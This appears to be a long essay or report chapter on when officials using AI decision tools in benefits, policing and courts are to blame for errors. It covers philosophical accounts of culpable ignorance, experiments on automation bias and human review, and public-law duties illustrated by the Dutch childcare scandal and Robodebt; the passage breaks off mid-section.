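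Econometrics has an imperfect but useful system of outside checks. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of national income had shrunk by 0.1 per cent a year on average. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet and found a coding error and other problems. He and two colleagues recalculated the figure as growth of 2.2 per cent. The original figure had influenced debate for three years, but someone with no official position could find the mistake because Reinhart and Rogoff shared their work.

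Forensic science is a less comforting comparison. Accredited laboratories follow written standards and defence lawyers can question analysts in court, but in 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had made erroneous statements about microscopic hair comparison in at least 90 per cent of the trial transcripts reviewed so far. For decades, courts had accepted the examiners' credentials and confidence as enough evidence that the method was reliable. Institutions that use AI must measure how often its outputs are wrong rather than rely on certificates alone.

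Ross observes that societies trust the bodies that certify experts because those bodies have proved themselves over time, and that these bodies can take a licence away. She writes that AI has a "short and checkered past". International bodies such as the IEEE and ISO are writing standards for AI, but an official can't yet treat compliance with those standards as comparable to a medical licence. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's experience in epochs, its passes through the training data, instead of years. This is unconvincing because repeated passes through the same files don't amount to experience of handling benefits cases, just as rereading a textbook doesn't amount to experience of treating patients.

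Her other suggestion is to build several independent models and see whether they agree, much like getting a second opinion from a doctor. This is better, as long as the models' errors are independent.

Some AI tools already have good outside testing. NIST's tests of facial recognition are more systematic than the evidence behind many older forensic methods. But they give more reason to trust the algorithm a developer chose to submit than to trust how a particular police force uses it.

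For many other tools, the main evidence comes from the company selling them. Outsiders can't repeat the company's tests without the data, and an update may make the results obsolete before anyone can check them. The same standard applies to AI tools and older methods. Officials can know less about a method when independent people have tested it, published its error rates and kept the power to withdraw approval. Without that outside oversight, the agency has to do more of the checking itself. An official should therefore trust a well-tested AI tool over an old forensic method whose error rate nobody has measured.

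### When ignorance excuses

An official who fails in this duty may harm someone without realising it. Holly Smith opens *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) with a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He was trying to help, but hadn't read a recent article in his medical journal that warned of the danger. Smith divides such cases into a "benighting act", which leaves a person ignorant, and a later "unwitting wrongful act", which the person commits because of that ignorance.

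A benighting act can take several forms. An official may investigate too little, for example by never opening a test report. She may prevent herself from learning something later, perhaps by switching off the log of wrong flags to save storage. Or she may have the facts but fail to see what follows from them, for example by treating a flag as proof even though she knows the base rate and the error rate.

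Smith found it difficult to say how far blame for not reading the journal extends to giving the oxygen. When the doctor gives the oxygen, he wants to save the child and believes he is doing so. His fault was his earlier failure to read the journal, and another doctor who skipped the same article might never treat a premature baby. If the two doctors were equally careless, it seems unfair to blame only the unlucky one for more than carelessness, but most people do hold him responsible for the injury. Clifford would judge the two doctors alike, and an agency can follow him at least in part by disciplining managers who don't read test reports, even if no one has been harmed yet.

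Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), defend a much stricter account of when people deserve blame. Their arguments differ in detail but share this outline:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply choose what to know, so people are to blame for ignorance only if it comes from an earlier blameworthy act, such as failing to ask.
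3. If they committed that earlier act out of ignorance too, the same test applies to it.
4. Blame must therefore go back to an act that the person knew was wrong at the time.

Such acts may be uncommon. A manager who skips a test report usually thinks it doesn't matter, or doesn't think about it at all. Zimmerman concludes that people deserve blame much less often than most people think, and Rosen concludes that observers can hardly ever be confident that anyone deserves it.

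William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from laziness, arrogance or indifference, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. This holds even if they didn't think at the time that they were doing wrong. A defender of the strict view can answer that a lazy person who sees nothing wrong with laziness had no reason, from his own point of view, to change. This reply seems weaker for officials than for private people. Someone who accepts power over other people's income or liberty also accepts known duties, so an official whose job was to check has a poor defence if he says he saw no reason to.

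Alexander Guerrero replied differently in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), arguing that people often know they are ignorant. A commander who is unsure whether a building holds civilians can be to blame for striking it without a pressing reason, even if he does not believe civilians are inside. Similarly, an official who realises she has no idea how often a tool is wrong already has a reason to be careful.

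Suppose a caseworker gets the fraud tool in her first week, with no training, and stops an honest family's payments because she takes a score of 90 to mean a 90 per cent probability of fraud. If nothing suggested that she was misreading the score, she has a good excuse, and the benighting act belongs to the manager who gave her the tool without instructions. The users who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records may have a similar excuse if nobody told them otherwise. But suppose six of the ten families the caseworker cuts off over the next month turn out to be honest. If the scores meant what she thinks, the chance of six or more mistakes in ten would be about 1 in 7,000. She can see that something is wrong without that calculation, and if she carries on without asking, her excuse is much weaker.

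On the strict view, the manager may be blameless too if he sincerely thought the tool needed no explanation, which would leave the wronged family with nobody to blame. FitzPatrick's account gives a more plausible answer, since anyone in charge of staff can be expected to ask whether the staff know how to use their equipment. Even if Rosen and Zimmerman are right about blame, the agency can move the manager to another job, train the staff and compensate the family.

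Now suppose the manager asked the vendor for the tool's error rate for self-employed claimants, and the vendor gave him a figure of 2 per cent that it knew to be false. He did what a careful person would do, so most of the blame belongs to the vendor. His excuse would be weaker if he had relied on a sales brochure, or if he could easily have tested the tool on closed files. At a true error rate of 20 per cent, a test on 200 honest households would have produced about 40 wrong flags instead of the expected four. The excuse covers only what he did before he learned the truth. After that, he has to stop relying on the figure and reopen the decisions that depended on it.

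The last official is a director whose staff have finished evaluating the tool. She has heard that the results are bad and tells her staff not to send them, because once she has read them she will have to suspend the tool. She can truthfully say later that she didn't know the error rate, but she suspected a problem and avoided the evidence because she expected it to confirm her suspicion. If she knew that this was wrong, she can be blamed even on Zimmerman and Rosen's view.

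She might instead persuade herself that evaluators always exaggerate, and end up sincerely confident in the tool. A strict theorist would then have to look back to when she began persuading herself, as Clifford did with the shipowner, who had "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". If her self-deception was never fully conscious, she might be excused on the strict view, but not on FitzPatrick's. FitzPatrick's is the better rule for public office, because under the strict view officials would have a stronger excuse the more thoroughly they deceived themselves.

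## What human review of AI outputs achieves

A director may approve a fraud tool that she knows makes mistakes because a caseworker will review each output before the agency stops anyone's payments. Most government policies on AI are based on the same assumption, that a reviewer will catch the tool's errors. Researchers have tested this by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it, and by comparing judges who see a tool's recommendation with judges who don't.

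### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to errors in the automated identification system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

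Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Selective adherence means following the advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, such as a stereotype.

An agency can't tell these apart by counting how often its staff agree with a tool. Suppose a tool flags 100 households for hidden income, and 80 of the flags are right. Half the households are immigrant families, and the tool is equally accurate for immigrant and non-immigrant households. Three caseworkers review the same 100 flags, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20.

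| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B | Caseworker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong flags accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Right decisions about 50 immigrant families | 46 | 34 | 40 |
| Right decisions about 50 other families | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| All right decisions | 92 | 68 | 68 |

Caseworker A catches most of the errors. B rejects flags more or less at random, and C accepts every flag against an immigrant family but doubts many of the others. C's total for immigrant families is better than B's, but she stopped payments to all ten honest families among them. The agency would have made 80 right decisions by accepting every flag, so it would have done better without B or C.

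Researchers test for automation bias by giving people wrong advice and evidence against it, then checking whether they make the mistake more often than they would without the advice. They test for algorithm aversion by checking whether people reject good advice more often when it comes from a machine than from an equally reliable person. They test for selective adherence by keeping the advice the same and changing whom it is about.

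### Experiments with civil servants, cadets and the public

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc made comparisons of this kind in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants decided on teachers' contracts using a prediction of each teacher's performance, which conflicted with other evidence. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction and others a human expert's. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true in the second, with 904 participants, but people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

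The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted, or whether the same people would be as careful after reviewing dozens of files in a day. Comparing responses to an algorithm and an expert also can't detect officials who follow all advice uncritically, because they treat the two alike.

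Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 experiment used a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. People with the least background in AI had about a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

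However, they counted every switch, including switches to the right answer. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested. The results therefore show who relies on AI more, but do not clearly show who relies on it too much.

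Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring overreliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

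The cadets also did much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for background in AI, so military training is a reasonable explanation. But the surveys were three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in between, which could also explain the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, and the cadets had an AI adviser in only about 520 easy rounds altogether, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as having rejected correct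 advice.

Both aircraft experiments also made people answer before they saw any advice. A caseworker who opens a file and sees a risk score at the top never forms an independent first opinion, so automation bias may be more common in offices than in these experiments.

### Judges and risk scores

The best field evidence comes from American courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judges. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score much simpler than a language model, in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score.

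The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how much the score influenced the judges, who might have made many of the same decisions without it. The review finds no sign in the available studies that judges lean too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. These findings are reassuring about automation bias, but disappointing for anyone who hoped the scores would improve decisions.

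Judges' reasons for overriding an algorithm's score matter a great deal. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. A 2023 version of their paper found that about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other judges did better than the algorithm. According to *Man and machine*, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. An override can therefore add important facts that the tool lacks or reintroduce a prejudice that it rightly excluded. With only 62 judges, though, these explanations are tentative.

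### Reviewing a language model's work

Language models allow a different kind of review, because they can cite the passages that support their recommendations. Courts in Los Angeles handle up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which a creditor can win because the alleged debtor never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. The audit found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough that the creditor should have lost, and another 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award. The 4 per cent figure represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

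One AI assistant checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant quotations and tables in the original filings. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest where the students had to search through long documents; there, they made up to 62 per cent fewer errors. This is some of the best evidence that people can review AI outputs well, although court staff who see hundreds of such files may behave differently.

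Citations are probably important because they help reviewers verify an AI's answer. Explanations of how a model reached its answer often increase misplaced trust, but Worledge and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on a model more appropriately when its explanation lets them verify the answer. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced the time they took by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to passages in the document, which they can easily skip reading when they have a summary.

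Human review of AI outputs depends on knowing that AI was used. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot drafted a report has no reason to look for a chatbot's mistakes. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in AI in the British public sector, conducted between June and August 2025. Several said that council staff were using ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, sometimes pasting in sensitive case notes. One said that well over a thousand people used it on their council's network each month. Seventeen interviews can't show how common secret or unsafe use is.

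### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument has four steps:

1. These policies depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes.
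2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably, even with training and explicit instructions to verify the output.
3. The promise of human review nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can adopt tools that would otherwise look too flawed to use.
4. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be checking it.

For the second step, Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Human review failed to protect people both when reviewers trusted the system too much, as in London, and when they trusted it too little.

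Green finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling on Eric Loomis. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores, but upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without them. There is no point in showing a judge a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's worries about its accuracy. The argument is convincing, though a score could still be useful if it only prompted a judge to look for more evidence.

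The second step now looks too broad. Green wrote before officials had widespread access to chatbots, and most of his evidence concerns risk scores, facial recognition and older kinds of automation. The Los Angeles study suggests that people can review an output well when they can compare it with a document. The cadets also did fairly well when they could check the aircraft's features. Reviewers do worst when they must judge a prediction about a person's future with little to check it against. If a policy requires "human review" without distinguishing these tasks, people will expect too much of review for some of them.

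### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the position Green describes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

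One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with the hardest part of the job and little practice at it. A caseworker who has approved a tool's recommendations for three years may be just as out of practice when she has to assess a difficult file herself.

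Green describes a similar pattern after Detroit police arrested an innocent man in 2020 because of a false face match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had acknowledged that the software misidentified people 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

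The detective was still at fault for treating a lead as an identification. How much blame a reviewer deserves depends on whether a careful person in the same job could have caught the mistake. A caseworker who must approve 160 files in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. If she misses a wrong payment date on page 40 of one file, the manager who set the quota is more to blame than she is. The West Midlands Police investigation, which includes senior officers, is a better model than what Detroit did.

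### Designs that could improve review

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output. Green accepts that this can help. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. All three designs made people stop and think, and taken together they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with showing an explanation alone. But participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. Judging first also takes longer, and it could make people cling to a wrong first answer.

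Agencies can also hide known errors among real outputs and count how many their reviewers catch. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers probably need such practice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers of a good AI tool may therefore become less vigilant because they so rarely see it fail.

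If an agency adds 50 errors to 5,000 outputs and its reviewers catch 15 of them, it learns that they are missing 70 per cent of errors like these. The agency must remove the planted errors before anyone acts on the outputs, and the errors have to resemble the tool's real mistakes. The main evidence for this method comes from studies of people looking for objects in images, so an agency would need to find out whether it also works for benefits files.

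An audit of approval times takes less effort and can expose a review that is impossible to do properly. Los Angeles court attorneys spent an average of four minutes on each default judgment case, although the files averaged about 55 pages and had more than a dozen requirements to verify. Trained research assistants took 14.1 minutes to apply the team's guidelines. But a slow approval doesn't prove that anyone read the file, and a reviewer who learns about the audit can wait before clicking. Audits of agreement rates are even easier to misread, since all three caseworkers in the earlier example agreed with the tool 80 per cent of the time. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. This pressures staff to reject good advice when a tool is right 98 per cent of the time.

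Many agencies require written reasons only when staff override a tool, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that incentive. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. That supports the general idea, but Green says researchers still need to evaluate measures such as requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Writing reasons for 100 outputs a day, at two minutes each, would also take more than three hours, and staff could ask a chatbot to write them. A useful compromise is to require one specific fact from the file that supports the decision, with its page number, and to check a random sample.

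Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using a tool in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Developers would test it first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would also keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

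The proposal to require approval before an AI tool is used would make leaders justify their choices before any harm occurs, so they would find it harder to blame a caseworker afterwards. But elected officials can approve a bad tool, and spending six months deliberating over a good tool for finding children in danger could leave some of those children unprotected. Lighter approval for small pilots, with full approval before wider use, would reduce the harm from delay. The requirement to test how people and the tool perform together is the strongest part of the proposal, and an agency could adopt it without waiting for a new law.

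### When overriding adds errors

Green also points out that agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Even a fairly good reviewer can make such a tool's results worse. Suppose a tool recommends stopping payments to 1,000 households, and 900 of the recommendations are right. A reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and only 10 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 60 errors but adds 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130.

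In general, let a be the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of right outputs that she rejects. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

c / f > a / (1 − a)

In this example, c/f is 6 and a/(1 − a) is 9, so overriding adds errors. If only 80 per cent of the outputs were right, a/(1 − a) would be 4, and the same reviewer would reduce errors from 200 to 160 per 1,000. Upgrading the tool can therefore cause a reviewer who used to reduce errors to add them, even if she works exactly as before.

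The reviewer's disagreement is still useful evidence. If she disagrees with a recommendation, the chance that it is wrong rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, that is too low to justify reversing the decision automatically, but it is a good reason to investigate. Suppose a colleague calls the employer in all 150 disputed cases and gets the right answer in 90 per cent of them.

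| | Honest families who lose payments | Dishonest households who keep them | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer rejects whenever she disagrees | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Colleague investigates each disagreement | 46 | 9 | 55 |

The total also counts all errors equally, although some matter more than others. With the earlier weights of 90 for wrongly stopping payments and 10 for wrongly continuing them, the tool alone causes a loss of 9,000. The reviewer's overrides reduce the loss to 4,500, even though there are more errors. A human veto over severe actions can therefore be justified even when the human is less accurate than the tool. By the same reasoning, letting the reviewer stop payments that the tool recommended continuing would be much harder to justify.

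People sometimes disagree about whether an override is an error. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy swayed the judges. *Judge AI* treats sympathy as legally irrelevant, so on that view, overriding the model out of sympathy would be a mistake. Someone who wants judges to temper the law with mercy might see the same override as the reason to have a judge.

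One simulated case is a narrow basis for either conclusion. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to that research, reports that other leading models also tended to follow the law and ignore nonlegal factors. But it also used GPT-5 to replicate a different experiment, in which neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party. None of these experiments tested what happens when a judge reviews a model's draft. An agency has to decide which departures from a tool's decisions it wants before it measures whether its reviewers improve those decisions.

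### Whether people and machines do better together

Combining human and machine judgement works less well than many policies assume. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed gains. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

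People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad. If so, an agency that buys a better tool can't assume that its existing reviewers will improve on it too.

A 2025 analysis of the American trial of risk scores found that the scores had not made judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with either the score or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. An agency therefore has to measure how well its staff alone, the tool alone and the two together perform on its own cases, separately for each kind of case. It may find that the tool does better alone when wage records are complete and current, but that caseworkers improve on it when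 a claimant has just changed jobs. It could then send the second group of cases to people who have time to call the employer, instead of asking the same people to approve everything.

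## What public law requires of officials who use AI

A family that loses its benefits because of a bad AI output can ask a court to review the decision. The court will usually examine how the agency reached its decision rather than decide whether the family had hidden income. In particular, it will check whether officials made reasonable inquiries, exercised their own discretion, gave reasons and heard the family's side. Courts developed these four duties for ministers, councils and police committees, mostly before any of them used computers. The details vary between countries and often depend on a particular statute, but the duties still apply when a program does part of the work.

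### The duty to inquire

In 1976 voters in the English borough of Tameside elected a new council, which planned to keep grammar schools that its predecessor had agreed to convert. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils properly before the school year began, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The law allowed this only if the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had no adequate grounds for thinking it was. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

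Under the Tameside duty, officials decide how far to investigate, and English courts will intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries were enough. A caseworker who checks a wage match against the employer's payroll doesn't also have to interview the neighbours. Her decision would be much harder to defend if she knew the matches were often wrong and checked nothing.

Statutes can impose further duties on officials. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the police's use of cameras in Cardiff that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and that its data protection assessment was flawed. It also found that the force had breached its statutory duty to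 consider the need to eliminate discrimination, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias.

The manufacturer had refused to reveal the software's training data. The court understood the commercial reasons for this, but held that the force couldn't delegate its duty and so still had to find out. It was also not enough for an officer to look at each match before anyone acted on it.

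The force broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, and this would have been so even if later tests had shown the software to be fair. The court did not find that the software was biased.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more lenient in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. He objected that he couldn't challenge his COMPAS score because its maker kept the weighting of the factors secret. The court replied that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report to a judge that contains a score must also give these warnings:

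- The maker's secrecy prevents anyone from disclosing how it calculates the score.
- The score relies on data about groups.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Loomis was decided on the constitutional right to due process and Bridges partly on an equality statute, but the two rulings show different ways of dealing with an official's ignorance. The English court required the police to find out whether the tool was biased, whereas the Wisconsin court let judges use a tool that might be unfair, as long as they knew that. The English approach is better for high-stakes decisions, because a judge who reads that a score may be unfair to minority defendants still doesn't know whether to discount it slightly or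 ignore it.

### Exercising one's own discretion

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland. He had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped any objection. An English court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A benefits manager who tells staff to stop payments whenever an AI tool recommends it makes the same mistake, unless a statute allows automatic decisions.

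An agency may still have a firm policy. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but the ministry refused to subsidise them because each cost less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that officials may follow a rule if they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits office could therefore adopt a threshold of 90 per cent, provided its caseworkers can depart from it when a claimant produces a letter from an employer.

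Requiring a person to make the decision can also hurt the public. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt. Two of three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge dissented, and his view seems fairer to people who rely on official letters, since an agency that enforces its automated decisions shouldn't be able to disown the ones it regrets.

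Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials now exercise much of their discretion earlier, when they choose a system's objectives, data and trade-offs. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that someone who reviews the outputs can make up for this. He proposes that agencies set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when staff must review it or shut it down. Vendors would have to show how their products meet these limits before winning a contract.

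This fits the law well, because whoever decides that a fraud tool should count a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm is making policy, and should have the legal authority to do so. Later review is still useful, since a system with sensible objectives can be wrong about a particular family.

### Giving reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts often require reasons when the stakes are high. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give reasons for departing from the minimum term that judges had recommended for a life prisoner. Without reasons, the prisoner could not tell whether the decision contained a mistake he could challenge.

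US courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to examine the relevant data or to explain its choice satisfactorily. The explanation must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. If a caseworker followed a risk score and then had a chatbot write a justification from the file, that justification would have the same problem, even if every sentence in it were true.

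Opaque tools make it hard to give genuine reasons, but the European Union's highest court has shown a practical way to do it. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to say how different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits office could tell a claimant that the tool would not have flagged her without a wage record from March, and she could then show that the record belonged to someone else.

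### Hearing the person affected

In *Ridge v Baldwin*, the House of Lords ruled against a police committee that had dismissed Brighton's chief constable without telling him the case against him or letting him answer it. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before officials stopped a recipient's payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing and set out a test that weighs the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of further safeguards and the burden on the government.

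The test resembles the earlier calculation of a check's value. Suppose an office calls each of 1,000 flagged households before stopping payments, at £20 a call. If 100 of the households are honest and the calls save 80 of them from losses of £2,000 each, the office spends £20,000 to prevent £160,000 of harm. The office would struggle to argue that the calls were too burdensome.

A hearing is of little use to people who can't find out what they have to answer. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a private company's software and could dismiss those with low scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial, reasoning that the company could keep its secret but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled.

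### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning algorithm to look for fraudulent childcare benefit claims. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, points out that the civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no explanation of the scores. They could not properly test the suspicion or tell parents what had caused it.

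The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small discrepancy. If parents had received €10,000 but could not prove that they had paid €200 of their own share, they might have to repay the full €10,000. Many parents struggled to find out which documents were missing.

The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. The algorithm selected some of them, and investigators pursued others because they had used particular childcare agencies. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding the authority's interpretation for years. The government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection regulator found the authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory,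 and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

Removing nationality from the algorithm would have ended one form of discrimination, but other families would still have faced ruin over minor errors. Parents also needed officials who could limit repayment to the amount missing, such as €200.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with simple arithmetic. Welfare recipients reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office held annual figures. From 2015, the government divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income, and the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

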